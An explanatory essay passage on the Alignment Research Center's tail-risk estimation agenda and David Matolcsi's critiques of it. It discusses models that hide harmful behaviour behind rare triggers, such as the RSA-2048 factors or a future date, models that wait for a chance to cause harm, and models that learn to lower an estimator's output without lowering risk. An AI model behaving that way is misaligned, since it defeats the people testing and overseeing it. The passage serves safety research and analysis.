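Some critics doubt that anyone can estimate these probabilities at all. The Alignment Research Center's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends three critical posts by David Matolcsi, a former researcher there. One of them, *Low Probability Estimation*, describes a test case in which ChatGPT is prompted with ten random English words, and the task is to estimate the probability that it writes a response of at least 100 words that ends with "I want to kill you". Matolcsi considers a reliable estimate clearly impossible because so many unlikely stories could lead to that ending.

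Matolcsi's second objection concerns correlations in the world. Suppose an analysis of a model's internals shows that it misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears twice in 10,000 samples. If the properties are independent, all three occur together with probability $8 \times 10^{-12}$. If they always occur together, the probability is $2 \times 10^{-4}$, or 25 million times higher. The true probability depends on how people write prompts, and that information may be in neither the model's weights nor the 10,000 samples. The objection is weaker for Wu and Hilton's testbed, where the input distribution is fully specified.

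Another difficulty is that bad behavior may have a trigger that no test distribution can plausibly include. Matolcsi cites Paul Christiano's example of a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a huge number published as a factoring challenge. Any distribution people could write in advance would give those factors an astronomically small probability, so even a perfect estimate of the probability of bad behavior would be too small to influence training.

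The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) concedes that accurately estimating the average output of an arbitrary efficient program is at least NP-hard, and so probably infeasible, but argues that the estimates don't have to be accurate. It reasons that a model that deliberately waits for an opportunity to cause harm will cause harm far more often than a harmless model does by accident, so an estimator would only have to detect that there are conditions under which the model would cause harm.

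The estimator could multiply the probabilities of separate parts, as in the Center's example of three independent conditions. Here the catastrophe has 20 parts, each with a probability of 1 in 100, so its probability is $10^{-40}$ if the parts are independent. If every part after the first had a probability of 1 in 10 given the earlier ones, the catastrophe's probability would be $10^{-21}$.

To limit this problem, the Center hopes for estimates that are "competitive with the AI system or the training process". If a model encodes the fact that two conditions tend to occur together, the estimator should use that fact too. If there is a reason why training selected a particular trigger, a process about as efficient as training should be able to find it. If there is no such reason, treating the trigger as random is a reasonable guess.

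Matolcsi calls this position reasonable for preventing deliberate catastrophes but doubts that it helps predict ordinary misbehaviour, since a model usually doesn't know how often something will trigger its misbehaviour. Matolcsi writes that a year at the Center was not enough to understand what it means to know as much as the training process does. Matolcsi is more positive about a modest version, which uses simpler tools and treats the estimate as a number to reduce in training, not as a real probability.

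The Alignment Research Center has kept its broad plan. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) proposes to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. Training against the estimate makes its errors more dangerous, because the model may learn behaviour that lowers the estimate without lowering the risk. The plan therefore calls for an estimator that stays accurate when a model is trained against it. A researcher who had returned to the Center wrote in a comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that its answers to such objections were "less ambiguous, more falsifiable" in 2026 than a year earlier.

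For the date example, Hilton suggests widening the test distribution. Testers who can't write a convincing article from 2032 could randomise the president's name and other details, so that the model might treat some combination as genuine. The estimator would then search for the internal signals that together set off the bad behaviour, without needing an input that activates all of them. Hilton acknowledges that nobody at the Center has demonstrated this on realistic transformers. Trained models contain a lot of structure, and a method that avoids sampling would have to find and use it.
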